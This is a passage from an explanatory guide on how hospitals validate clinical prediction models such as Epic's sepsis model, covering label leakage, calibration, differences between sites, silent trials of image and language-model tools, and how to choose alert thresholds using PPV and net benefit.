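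Small hospitals can struggle to collect enough records. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases among 11,215 encounters (0.9%). At that rate, the formula requires about 41,900 encounters, or nearly 21 months of records from both hospitals combined. The 102 cases were enough to estimate the AUROC fairly precisely (0.89, confidence interval 0.86 to 0.92). But if the model had caught 60% of those cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity would have run from about 50% to 70%. A small hospital can therefore find out whether a model ranks its patients well long before it can tell whether the predicted risks are accurate.

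### Discarding scores that came too late

A score calculated after the condition begins or treatment starts comes too late to be a useful warning, so the analysts delete those scores before they calculate anything. Kamran and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order that suggested clinicians suspected sepsis, then used the highest remaining score for each hospital stay.

That cut-off, which took version 1's AUROC below chance, also lowered its sensitivity at the hospital's threshold from 79% with all scores to 20%, and its PPV from 16% to 5%. The AUROC also depended on the choice of order. It was 0.53 for scores from before the blood culture and 0.61 for scores from before fluids, probably because clinicians tend to order a culture when they already have a strong suspicion.

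Label leakage does not account for all of this fall, because early scores also draw on less data. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. Using each patient's highest score also tends to give higher values to patients who are observed for longer. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria 5 hours after admission, whereas patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, patients with sepsis had about 15 scores and those without had about 258, giving them many more chances of a high one. This method is realistic, because alerts on a real ward work the same way, but it may help explain how an AUROC can fall below 0.5.

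To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, not clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Both models had less data after this change, so the larger fall in Epic's model is better evidence than the fall alone that it depended on what clinicians had already done.

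Version 2 seems to have less of this problem, but the evidence is less clear than Dutta and colleagues suggest. They report "no significant degradation" when they used only scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis. For Sepsis-3, deleting the scores that followed a blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC, but the main analysis had already removed most of those scores because it defined onset as the time of a culture or antibiotics. Using the first lactate order as the cutoff was a more informative test, and it lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

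In the same lactate test, another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), improved from 0.24 to 0.38. AUPRC averages PPV over all levels of sensitivity. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so the rise may only mean that sepsis was more common among the patients who remained in the analysis. Clinicians order lactate for people who look ill, and sepsis is harder to pick out among them than among all emergency department visitors.

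Wong and colleagues found a much smaller effect at four other health systems. When they moved the cut-off for patients with sepsis to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. If Dutta and colleagues also cut short the records of patients without sepsis, or left out patients who never had a lactate test, the two studies tested the model on different tasks. A hospital that runs this test should report how it treated patients without an order, how many patients remained, and how many of those had sepsis.

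### Measuring accuracy, calibration and differences between patients

Analysts should calculate the AUROC separately for each type of unit that will receive alerts. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC for predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis is harder to distinguish in intensive care, as it is at hospitals with sicker patients. Within the emergency department, the AUROC for the whole encounter was also lower among patients whom triage nurses put in the most urgent category (0.74) than among those in the middle category (0.88).

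Hospitals also need results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Dutta and colleagues measured a Sepsis-3 AUROC of 0.92 in Black patients and 0.88 in White patients. This does not necessarily mean the model served Black patients better, because the AUROC tended to be higher in groups with less sepsis, and 2.1% of Black patients had sepsis compared with 3.3% of White patients. Wong and colleagues saw the same tendency and no other major differences. Two groups can have the same AUROC but different sensitivities at the same alert threshold, so the hospital should compare sensitivity and PPV between groups at the threshold it plans to use.

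Checking calibration requires a graph of predicted against observed risk, because a single number can look good while the model is wrong for many patients. Riley and colleagues describe a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its observed/expected ratio was 1.01 but its calibration slope was 0.72, where 1 is ideal for both. The model was accurate for most patients, whose risk was low, but overestimated risk for patients with predicted risks above 20%. Sorting patients by predicted risk into ten equal groups would have hidden much of this error, because nine of the groups would have been below 20%.

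Such an error may not matter, because a doctor would probably treat patients with a 30% and a 50% risk of death the same way. The model was well calibrated between 5% and 10%, where a decision might change.

Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so the analysts must convert it into one before measuring calibration. Dutta and colleagues divided the score by 100 and found an average calibration error of 0.05 for Sepsis-3. This error was larger than the average risk, since only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis. A table of the observed sepsis rate in each score range would be more useful to clinicians.

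### How much results differ between hospitals

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. To compare the systems fairly, they found the score at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
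| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gave 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row is the 60% sensitivity multiplied by the share of sepsis cases that had a usable score. The study left out patients who had no usable score because they met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Many of them may have been so obviously ill that nobody needed an alert. But a hospital that counts all its sepsis cases should expect the model to flag fewer than 60% of them, and at Michigan the difference was 18 percentage points.

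The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that starts during a hospital stay is harder to predict, because it often develops in patients who already have several other problems. Michigan and Oregon, the two systems with the lowest AUROCs, supplied data only from a large referral hospital. Their patients stayed longer and had more sepsis.

At the score that gave 60% sensitivity, 17% of Michigan patients without sepsis triggered an alert, compared with 4% at MetroHealth. Michigan's positive predictive value was therefore lower than MetroHealth's, even though sepsis was more prevalent at Michigan.

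The scores ranged widely, from 14 to 37, partly because each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients before launch. The four systems were therefore running different versions of the same product. A score of 30 at Emory may not mean the same risk as a 30 at Michigan, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

All four systems were already showing version 2's alerts to clinicians during the study, which makes the results harder to interpret. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because these orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, the alert can help create the diagnosis that confirms it. An alert can also seem wrong because it led to early treatment that prevented the organ failure needed for the diagnosis.

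Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think the distortion was small. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after launch, and clinicians had already been receiving alerts from version 1. These reasons are fairly persuasive, but the rate could also have stayed stable because opposite errors cancelled out. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians could not see the scores, so the alerts could not have influenced the diagnoses.

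Version 1 kept running in the background at the four systems, so the study could compare it with version 2 on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. The systems had adjusted version 2 to local data, while version 1 used fixed weights. The study therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new design and how much from the local adjustment.

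Accuracy can vary almost as much within one network. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, tested version 1 at nine connected hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. They later supplied the results for each hospital to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, little better than chance, to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12% and highest at the two with rates below 5%. At the other five, it did not consistently track the sepsis rate, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from that of other illnesses. A network that had tested the model at only one of its hospitals could have misjudged its accuracy at several others.

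Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. For the sepsis model, the pooled AUROC was 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Epic's figures were also too high for its end-of-life index (0.89, compared with a pooled 0.76) and, slightly, for its readmission model (0.73, compared with 0.70). Its figure for the deterioration index was about right (0.80, compared with 0.79).

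The pooled sepsis figure is weaker evidence than it appears. It covers only version 1 and rests on three studies. One is the nine-hospital study, and the other two come from Michigan Medicine and cover overlapping periods, so some patients are probably counted twice. The deterioration index result may be more instructive. Epic's average was accurate, but in one of the pooled studies the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals, so a buyer could not predict local performance from the average alone.

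### Accepting, recalibrating, retraining or rejecting the model

There is no generally accepted minimum AUROC or PPV. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests a PPV of 60% as a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions, but version 2 did not reach 50% at any threshold at Mass General Brigham. A hospital that required 60% would have to reject it. A lower PPV can be reasonable if the response to an alert is quick and harmless, such as a nurse repeating the vital signs, but would be too low if every alert led to antibiotics.

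If the model ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, the hospital can recalibrate it, which makes the probabilities more accurate without changing the ranking. For example, if only 70 patients develop the condition for every 100 the model predicts, analysts can lower all the predictions. Recalibration can't fix a model that doesn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones well, because the ranking stays the same. If clinicians see only an alert, moving the alert threshold has the same effect as recalibrating.

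A model that ranks patients poorly needs retraining on local data, if the vendor allows it. The team at Mass General Brigham trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024. The two sets must be separate, because a model may do well on its own training patients by reproducing chance patterns. The AUROC was 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had measured at its three development sites. This is encouraging, since models usually do worse at a new institution. But neither this study nor the four-system one included a copy without local training, so the size of the benefit from local training is unknown.

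One disadvantage of local training is that the model learns from diagnoses that depend on local habits, and a good AUROC can hide this problem. If a hospital's doctors tend to order cultures late for older patients with vague symptoms, the training data will date sepsis late in those patients, and the model may learn to do the same.

A hospital also may not be free to retrain a model. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, argue that a hospital can stop using an AI device that performs poorly but cannot adjust it without the manufacturer, which has the technical access and the regulatory responsibility. Some of these researchers work for a device manufacturer, but the point about access holds for any model whose vendor keeps its workings secret. A retrained model is a new model, so the hospital must test it again.

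Rejecting the model is the right choice if it still ranks patients poorly after retraining or if its alerts come too late. In Houston, the median warning time was zero. Lowering the threshold alone would not have solved that problem, because earlier alerts would have come with many more false ones. Even at the existing threshold, fewer than one in thirteen alerts came within six hours before sepsis.

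### Whether local tests should replace external ones

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals and researchers rely too much on tests at other institutions. They instead propose "recurring local validation", in which each hospital tests a model before launch and repeats the test at intervals for as long as the model is in use. The idea comes from the software industry, where engineers routinely monitor and update models after release.

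Youssef and colleagues give several reasons for testing a model on the hospital's own patients. Researchers often choose external data because the data are available, not because they resemble the patients the model will be used on. Patients and treatment also change over time. A model's benefit depends on what local staff do with its output, which a test elsewhere cannot measure. Many models also use inputs that depend on how a particular hospital works, such as when clinicians order tests. Youssef and colleagues suggest that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one should ask how that was possible.

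The results for Epic's sepsis model support much of this argument. Version 1's accuracy at one hospital was a poor guide to its accuracy at another, even within the same network. The case for local testing is stronger for version 2 because each customer can train its own copy, so a good result at Emory applies to a model that Michigan does not have.

Local tests should not replace external ones. A hospital cannot test every product on the market, so it needs results from elsewhere to decide which ones to test. Hospitals that have not tested anything can also learn of problems from published external tests. Hundreds of hospitals could learn of version 1's weaknesses because the Michigan researchers published their results. *From bedside to bench* describes external validation as essential for any tool that will be used outside the setting where it was developed, while accepting that no tool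 is ever fully validated. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sensibly proposes local tests for a model that one institution will use, and both local and external tests for a model intended for wider use. Hellmeier and colleagues, who also favor repeated local tests, still require at least one external test before a product goes on sale.

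The proposal is harder to apply at small hospitals. In a longer version of their article, *All models are local* (2023), Youssef and colleagues consider whether a hospital without data could use a model that had worked in a similar population. They answer that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still differ in equipment and workflow. They recommend a pilot phase, and add that even a small amount of local data can help adjust a model.

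A small number of cases may be enough to adjust a model, but testing it takes more. If a hospital had 100 sepsis cases and used half of them to adjust the model, it would have 50 left to test it. A measured sensitivity of 60% would then have a confidence interval from about 46% to 74%, which is too wide to show whether the adjustment had helped.

Staff may be even scarcer than data. The test requires someone who can extract records, someone who understands the statistics, and clinicians who will read charts. Independent hospitals test their models least, and they would need these staff to follow advice to test more often.

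A shared testing service could deal with much of this. The four-system study is a useful precedent because each system analyzed its own patients with the same method, and the researchers combined the results without exchanging patient data. A group of small hospitals could pay one team to write the sepsis definition, the data queries and the analysis. Ten hospitals the size of the two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham would together reach the 41,900 encounters in about four months.

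The service would still need someone at each hospital to match the inputs and read a sample of charts. It should also report each hospital's own result, with its confidence interval, next to the combined one. The combined result could be good even if the model did little better than chance at one hospital. EHR vendors have the data access to run such a service cheaply, but they sell the models. A university or a hospital association would have less reason to favor a particular result.

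## Running the model silently before clinicians see it

A test on past records can measure how well a model ranks patients, but it does not show whether the data would have reached the model complete and on time. A silent trial, also called shadow mode, checks this. The hospital runs the model on current patients in its live systems and hides the output from the clinicians who treat them. Analysts later compare the output with what happened to the patients.

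### What live data add

Staff have finished filling in old records by the time analysts extract them, but a live model has only what the record contains at that moment. That may not include the vital signs a nurse took half an hour ago or a diagnosis that a coder adds after discharge. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for running silent trials in pathology and list other things that only a live run can test: whether the system can find eligible patients in real time, obtain their data, complete the calculation and return the result while it is still useful. The AUROC does not reveal failures at these stages because it excludes patients who never receive a score.

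A live run also counts the alerts staff would have received, and it uses the hospital's current patients, equipment and treatments. Because clinicians cannot see the output, as at Mass General Brigham, the alerts cannot influence the diagnoses used to evaluate them.

Accuracy does not always fall on live data. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model that uses a language model to read the clinical notes when the risk score is borderline. Its sensitivity was 72% and its PPV 53% on past emergency patients at UC San Diego. On 754 live encounters in May and June 2024, when notes could still be incomplete, they were 71% and 58%. This run may not have been silent, because the system could send alerts to nurses.

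### Steps and launch criteria

1. **Freeze the version.** The team records the model version, the alert threshold, the matching of inputs and any prompt, and changes none of them during the trial. If it has to repair something, it starts counting again with new patients.
2. **Hide the output.** The scores go to a separate database that the treating clinicians cannot open. Someone should also check that no patient list or report in the EHR displays them by default.
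3. **Log scores and inputs.** The log needs every score with its time, the inputs exactly as the model received them, and every failed calculation. Campanella and colleagues' software records a failure as a result of its own, so analysts can account for each case. It also recognizes a slide it has already submitted to the same model version and does not count it twice.
4. **Collect outcomes.** The team applies the same definition and cut-off times as in the test on old records. Clinicians should also read some charts. In San Diego, two of them reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so those alerts might still have been useful.
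5. **Compare the results with criteria set in advance.** The team should also decide beforehand whether a failure means repairing the model and repeating the trial, or rejecting the product.

No standard criteria exist, so each hospital has to choose its own. The figures below are illustrations for a sepsis alert.

| Measure | Example of a launch criterion |
|---|---|
| Eligible patients who received a score | At least 98% |
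| Failed calculations | Below 1% |
| Delay between a new laboratory result and the updated score | Under 30 minutes in 95% of cases |
| Blank values for each input | Within 5 percentage points of the rate in old records |
| Sensitivity, using scores from before clinicians acted | Confidence interval entirely above 40% |
| PPV | At least 15% |
| Alerts per day | No more than the responding team can assess |
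| Median warning time | At least 1 hour |

The trial has to last until enough patients have developed the condition to estimate the model's sensitivity. A few weeks may be enough to measure delays and the number of alerts. But a hospital with 50 sepsis cases a month needs two months to collect 100, and its sensitivity estimate will still be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

The team also needs a plan for when a hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger, such as when image-reading software marks a brain bleed that the radiologist's report does not mention. Withholding the finding would protect the experiment but could harm the patient. The plan should name a clinician outside the treating team to review such disagreements, set a deadline for the review, and specify whom to call if the clinician agrees with the software. Analysts can keep the patient in the accuracy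 figures but should note that the trial changed the patient's care.

Acting on urgent findings during a silent trial is easier with images than with risk scores. A radiologist can look at a scan again and often confirm or dismiss the finding within minutes. Most high sepsis scores are false alarms, and phoning the ward about each one would amount to launching the model. A hospital may reasonably decide that nobody will read the scores in real time, since patients then receive the care they would have had without the model. But it should make that decision with its ethics or safety committee before the trial starts. If it does want to act on urgent findings, staff must be able to trace patients from the log.

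### The kidney model that flagged everyone

In *The silent trial*, a study often cited for its method, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis. In this condition, the kidney swells because urine does not drain properly. The swelling often resolves without treatment, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery, and the model was meant to identify them early. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. The team chose a threshold intended to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because the clinicians considered a missed obstruction particularly harmful.

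From August to December 2020, a separate research group ran the model on new patients' images without showing the clinicians the results. The data covered 523 kidneys, counting repeat scans separately, of which 136 were obstructed. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged every kidney, so its specificity was 0% even though its sensitivity was 100%.

The researchers first looked for differences in the patients. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42%, compared with 36%). Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

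They then found that the model had learned from JPEG images, whereas the new images were PNG files. Putting the new images through the original cropping and adjustment steps did not help, but saving them as JPEGs and loading them again raised the AUROC to 0.85 with age and side, and 0.84 without. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint patterns in an image, and the model may have come to depend on these effects.

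The 0.85 came from the same images the team had used to find the fault, so it needed confirmation on new ones. The researchers retrained the model on the original and first-trial data combined, then ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUROC was 0.91 with age and side and 0.92 without, so the extra inputs did not improve it. With age and side, the model flagged 97% of the 75 obstructed kidneys, and its specificity was 54%. That is about 73 correct flags and 293 false ones, a PPV of 20%.

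Kwong and colleagues also compared groups of patients and found a sensitivity above 90% in all of them. Some groups were too small for this to be reassuring. For example, the model found all six obstructions in girls, but that result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that reviewing the differences between the two populations before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. That is good advice if the review includes the files, because comparing the patients alone would have pointed to age and side.

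### Hospital stays and chest X-rays

A fall in accuracy can also seem small enough to dismiss. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, that predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay longer than three days. The model was 88% accurate on old records and 78% accurate in a six-month silent trial of 1,052 admissions in 2024. The researchers call the results consistent, but the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%. The model correctly identified a smaller share of long stays (82%, down from 91%) and of short stays (70%, down from 79%), so a different mix of the two cannot fully explain the fall in accuracy.

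Timing may be part of the explanation. With the old records, the researchers gave the model data from the whole first day and assumed that it had the initial diagnosis codes from the start. In the silent trial, the model made its predictions on admission, when some of these data may not have been available. If the researchers had set a minimum accuracy in advance, they would have known whether 78% was good enough for planning beds.

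A silent run can also help a hospital configure a product. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran an image reader in shadow mode at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. The software looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, and each site must decide which of them should move an X-ray up the reporting queue. The team, which included staff of the supplier, collected 13,802 X-rays requested by general practitioners in June and July 2024. It also ran the software on past X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, then compared three settings:

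| Abnormalities that trigger priority | GP X-rays flagged | Known cancers flagged | X-rays to report per cancer found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | 1,490 (11%) | 1,164 (91%) | 12 |
| 32 | 2,987 (22%) | 1,229 (96%) | 23 |
| 41 | 5,234 (38%) | 1,247 (97%) | 39 |

A group of radiologists, reporting radiographers and chest physicians chose the middle setting. Increasing the number of abnormalities from 32 to 41 would have flagged about 2,250 more X-rays in two months and found roughly two more cancers.

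Nobody followed up the GP patients, so the last column depends on the team's assumption that 1% of them had a detectable cancer. Radiologists had already described the known cancers as abnormal and in need of follow-up. The results therefore show how well the software would speed up the reporting of visible cancers, but not whether it would find those that radiologists miss. The trusts used the trial as evidence for the safety case that England's DCB0160 standard requires.

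### Testing a language-model adviser

Clinicians have to grade a language model's written advice because it has no score to compare with an outcome. The hospital gives the model real cases as they arrive, stores its advice without showing it to the treating clinicians, and asks other clinicians to judge it against local guidelines.

Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, used a variant of this method at Singapore General Hospital. Their chatbot combined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 35 of the hospital's own protocols on preparing patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual before entering a question and reading the chatbot's answer. Anesthesiologists graded the answers against the hospital's protocols. When the protocols did not cover a question, the graders used international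 guidelines and published evidence or, failing that, expert consensus. They separated errors that could harm a patient from harmless ones.

The team had set a benchmark of 95% accuracy, and the adviser answered 78 of 80 questions correctly (97.5%). With so few questions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The researchers submitted each question twice more, and the adviser was right all three times on 75 of them. On one question it made the same dangerous error every time, telling staff to stop the diabetes drug empagliflozin one day before surgery instead of three. The hospital's protocol gave the three-day rule for the whole drug class but named only a related drug as an example. When the team added empagliflozin by name, all three answers were correct.

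Ke and colleagues report a final accuracy of 97.9%, significantly above 95%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they counted three answers to each question as separate tests and included the corrected answers to the question that had exposed the fault. As with the kidney model, a repair needs to be tested on new cases.

Graders also need something to compare the advice with, since senior doctors often disagree. In Singapore, agreement between them was only moderate. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* offers a good design, although it used past visits rather than a hidden live system. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 visits without knowing whether the list of diagnoses and orders they saw came from one of two AI models or from the treating clinicians. They marked every item they disagreed with and everything missing. The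 researchers had decided in advance to count a difference of up to one such item per visit as equivalent.

Detecting rare harmful advice requires many more cases. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, audited 100 visits with an early version of its adviser, AI Consult, and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. The true rate could still have been as high as about 3%. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes this audit and a later version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A shadow mode logged the later version's advice without showing it to clinicians, but live use still revealed delays that testing had missed. The delays mattered because clinicians found it awkward to reverse a plan they had already explained to the patient.

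Using a second language model as the grader would make large samples cheaper to grade, but the hospital would then have to validate two models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader that works in one hospital system may do worse in another, and suggests running the grader silently too. In the Nairobi study, physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the adviser, while grading by GPT-4.1 showed a 22% reduction.

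Silent tests of language models on live hospital cases are still scarce. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered trials, found almost no prospective evaluation of generative AI. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (2026) compared a model's antibiotic advice with doctors' prescriptions in 493 past hospital admissions. The model's choices followed the study's prescribing rules more closely than the doctors' did. The researchers say this does not show that the advice was safe, and they call for a silent trial on current patients.

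Any result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that suppliers release new model versions, organizations adjust their prompts, and the documents a model consults change over time. Even a small edit can matter. In the Singapore case, adding a few words to one protocol turned three wrong answers into right ones, and another edit could do the reverse. The hospital should therefore keep its graded cases, submit them several times after every change, and have clinicians grade the new answers. After changing models, it should also repeat the silent trial on new patients, because good results on the old cases may partly reflect earlier adjustments made to fit those cases.

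A hospital can freeze the model version more easily if it runs the model on its own computers, as a German clinic did with two small models in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*. If the supplier hosts the model, the hospital depends on the supplier to tell it about updates.

### What counts as silent

Published silent trials are hard to compare. The largest review, in Nature Health in 2026, identified 75 of them in 16 countries. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), their methods and measures varied greatly. Some trials used measures that were not clinically useful, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, add that the review found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal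 guidance. They reviewed 18 studies of AI after development and also concluded that silent testing is not yet standardized.

The studies above use terms inconsistently. The antibiotic study was labeled "shadow-mode" although it used old records, and the Singapore team called its trial silent although staff read each answer after making their decision. A hospital that reads a vendor's report of a silent trial should ask whether the patients were current, who could see the output and when, and whether anyone changed the model during the trial. Project CANAIRI, described by McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, is developing guidance for such trials.

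### How clinicians would respond

A silent trial cannot show what clinicians will do with the output. Joshi and colleagues stress that a model improves care only by changing decisions, which it cannot do while its output is hidden. Clinicians may ignore a correct alert, or the alert may reach a nurse who has already called the doctor.

Clinicians may also follow bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a system whose advice clinicians could see at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. A silent trial could also have found these recommendations, but it could not have shown that 67 of them would appear in the clinicians' final notes. Nor could it have shown that in 118 visits, which may overlap with those 67 cases, a risk in the clinician's first version would be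 gone from the final notes.

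## Choosing the alert threshold and forecasting the number of alerts

Before launch, the hospital has to choose the alert threshold, which is the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients with the condition, often earlier, but also produces more false alerts. Analysts can estimate these effects for any threshold the hospital is considering by using the scores and outcomes logged during the silent trial.

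### From accuracy to alerts per day

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. The study used a threshold of 25, which Epic had recommended for a first evaluation. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalizations. At that threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%.

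Suppose a hospital with 20,000 encounters a year gets the same results. It will have 660 encounters with sepsis and 19,340 without. The number of alerts follows directly:

true alerts = encounters × prevalence × sensitivity = 20,000 × 0.033 × 0.62 = 409

false alerts = encounters × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) = 20,000 × 0.967 × 0.124 = 2,398

PPV = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts) = 409 / 2,807 = 14.6%

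NNE = 1 / PPV = 6.9

The hospital would get about eight alerts a day and would still miss 251 sepsis cases a year. The number of encounters affects the workload but not the PPV, because true and false alerts increase in the same proportion.

Prevalence has the opposite effect. If only 1.5% of encounters involve sepsis and the model is otherwise equally accurate, the number of alerts hardly changes, but half as many of them are true:

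| | Prevalence 3.3% | Prevalence 1.5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Encounters with sepsis | 660 | 300 |
| True alerts a year | 409 | 186 |
| False alerts a year | 2,398 | 2,443 |
| Alerts a day | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| PPV | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| NNE | 6.9 | 14.1 |

Small changes in specificity matter a great deal when a condition is rare. For half of the alerts to be true at a prevalence of 3.3%, the model could raise only 409 false alerts among 19,340 encounters. That would require a specificity of 97.9% with no loss of sensitivity.

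A single threshold can also work very differently in patients of different ages. At Tufts, the model flagged 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, but less than 1% of those under 34. The older group made up a quarter of hospitalizations and produced about 60% of the false alerts. In the younger group, the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases. A hospital with many elderly patients should therefore expect more than eight alerts a day from 20,000 encounters.

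### Weighing true alerts against false ones

PPV does not tell a hospital whether seven assessments are a fair price for finding one case of sepsis. That depends on what the assessment involves and how much harm a missed case does. Net benefit, a measure from decision analysis, puts true and false alerts on one scale:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, and p is the lowest risk at which acting on an alert is worthwhile. If 10% is the lowest risk of sepsis at which clinicians would assess a patient, they accept nine unnecessary assessments for each case found. The fraction p / (1 − p) is then 1/9, so each false alert cancels one-ninth of a true one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this fraction to the exchange rate a trader needs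 to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

With p at 10%, the example hospital's net benefit is 409 / 20,000 − (2,398 / 20,000) × 1/9, or about 0.007. This is worth as much as finding 7 sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters without a single false alert. The alert also has to do better than two simple policies, acting on every patient and acting on none:

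| Lowest risk worth acting on (p) | Act on alerts | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 19 | 23 | 0 |
| 5% | 14 | −18 | 0 |
| 10% | 7 | −74 | 0 |
| 20% | −10 | −209 | 0 |

*Net benefit per 1,000 encounters at a prevalence of 3.3%.*

Acting on alerts is better than acting on no one if the PPV, here 14.6%, is higher than p, and better than acting on everyone if the risk among unflagged patients, here 1.5%, is lower than p. The alert is therefore useful for any p between 1.5% and 14.6%. In the hospital with a prevalence of 1.5%, the PPV is 7.1%, so at a p of 10% the net benefit is −4 per 1,000 and the hospital would do better without the alert.

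Clinicians should agree on p, or a reasonable range for it, before they see these results. Vickers and colleagues call choosing p from the results a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding", because p expresses how clinicians value the outcomes, which can't be determined from the model. If a nurse only has to repeat the vital signs after an alert, p might be as low as 3%.

The alert threshold is separate from p. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a p of 10% does not mean that alerts should start at a score of 10. Once clinicians have settled on p, analysts can compare the net benefit of several alert thresholds.

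The results from Mass General Brigham show how much p affects the choice. At a threshold of 9, Dutta and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 82% and a PPV of 11%, with alerts in 21% of encounters, which would have meant about 250 alerts a day across the nine hospitals. A higher threshold with a sensitivity of 60% had a PPV of 20% and would have meant about 104 alerts a day. With p at 10%, the net benefit is about 3 per 1,000 at the lower threshold and 10 per 1,000 at the higher one.

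The lower threshold adds about 146 alerts a day and finds about eight more cases, so only 5% of the added alerts are true. Staff would have to assess about 19 of them to find one more case, whereas the NNE for all alerts at that threshold is 8.7. The lower threshold is therefore the better choice only if p is below about 5%. A hospital considering a lower threshold should calculate the PPV of the added alerts separately, because the overall PPV overstates how many of them are true.

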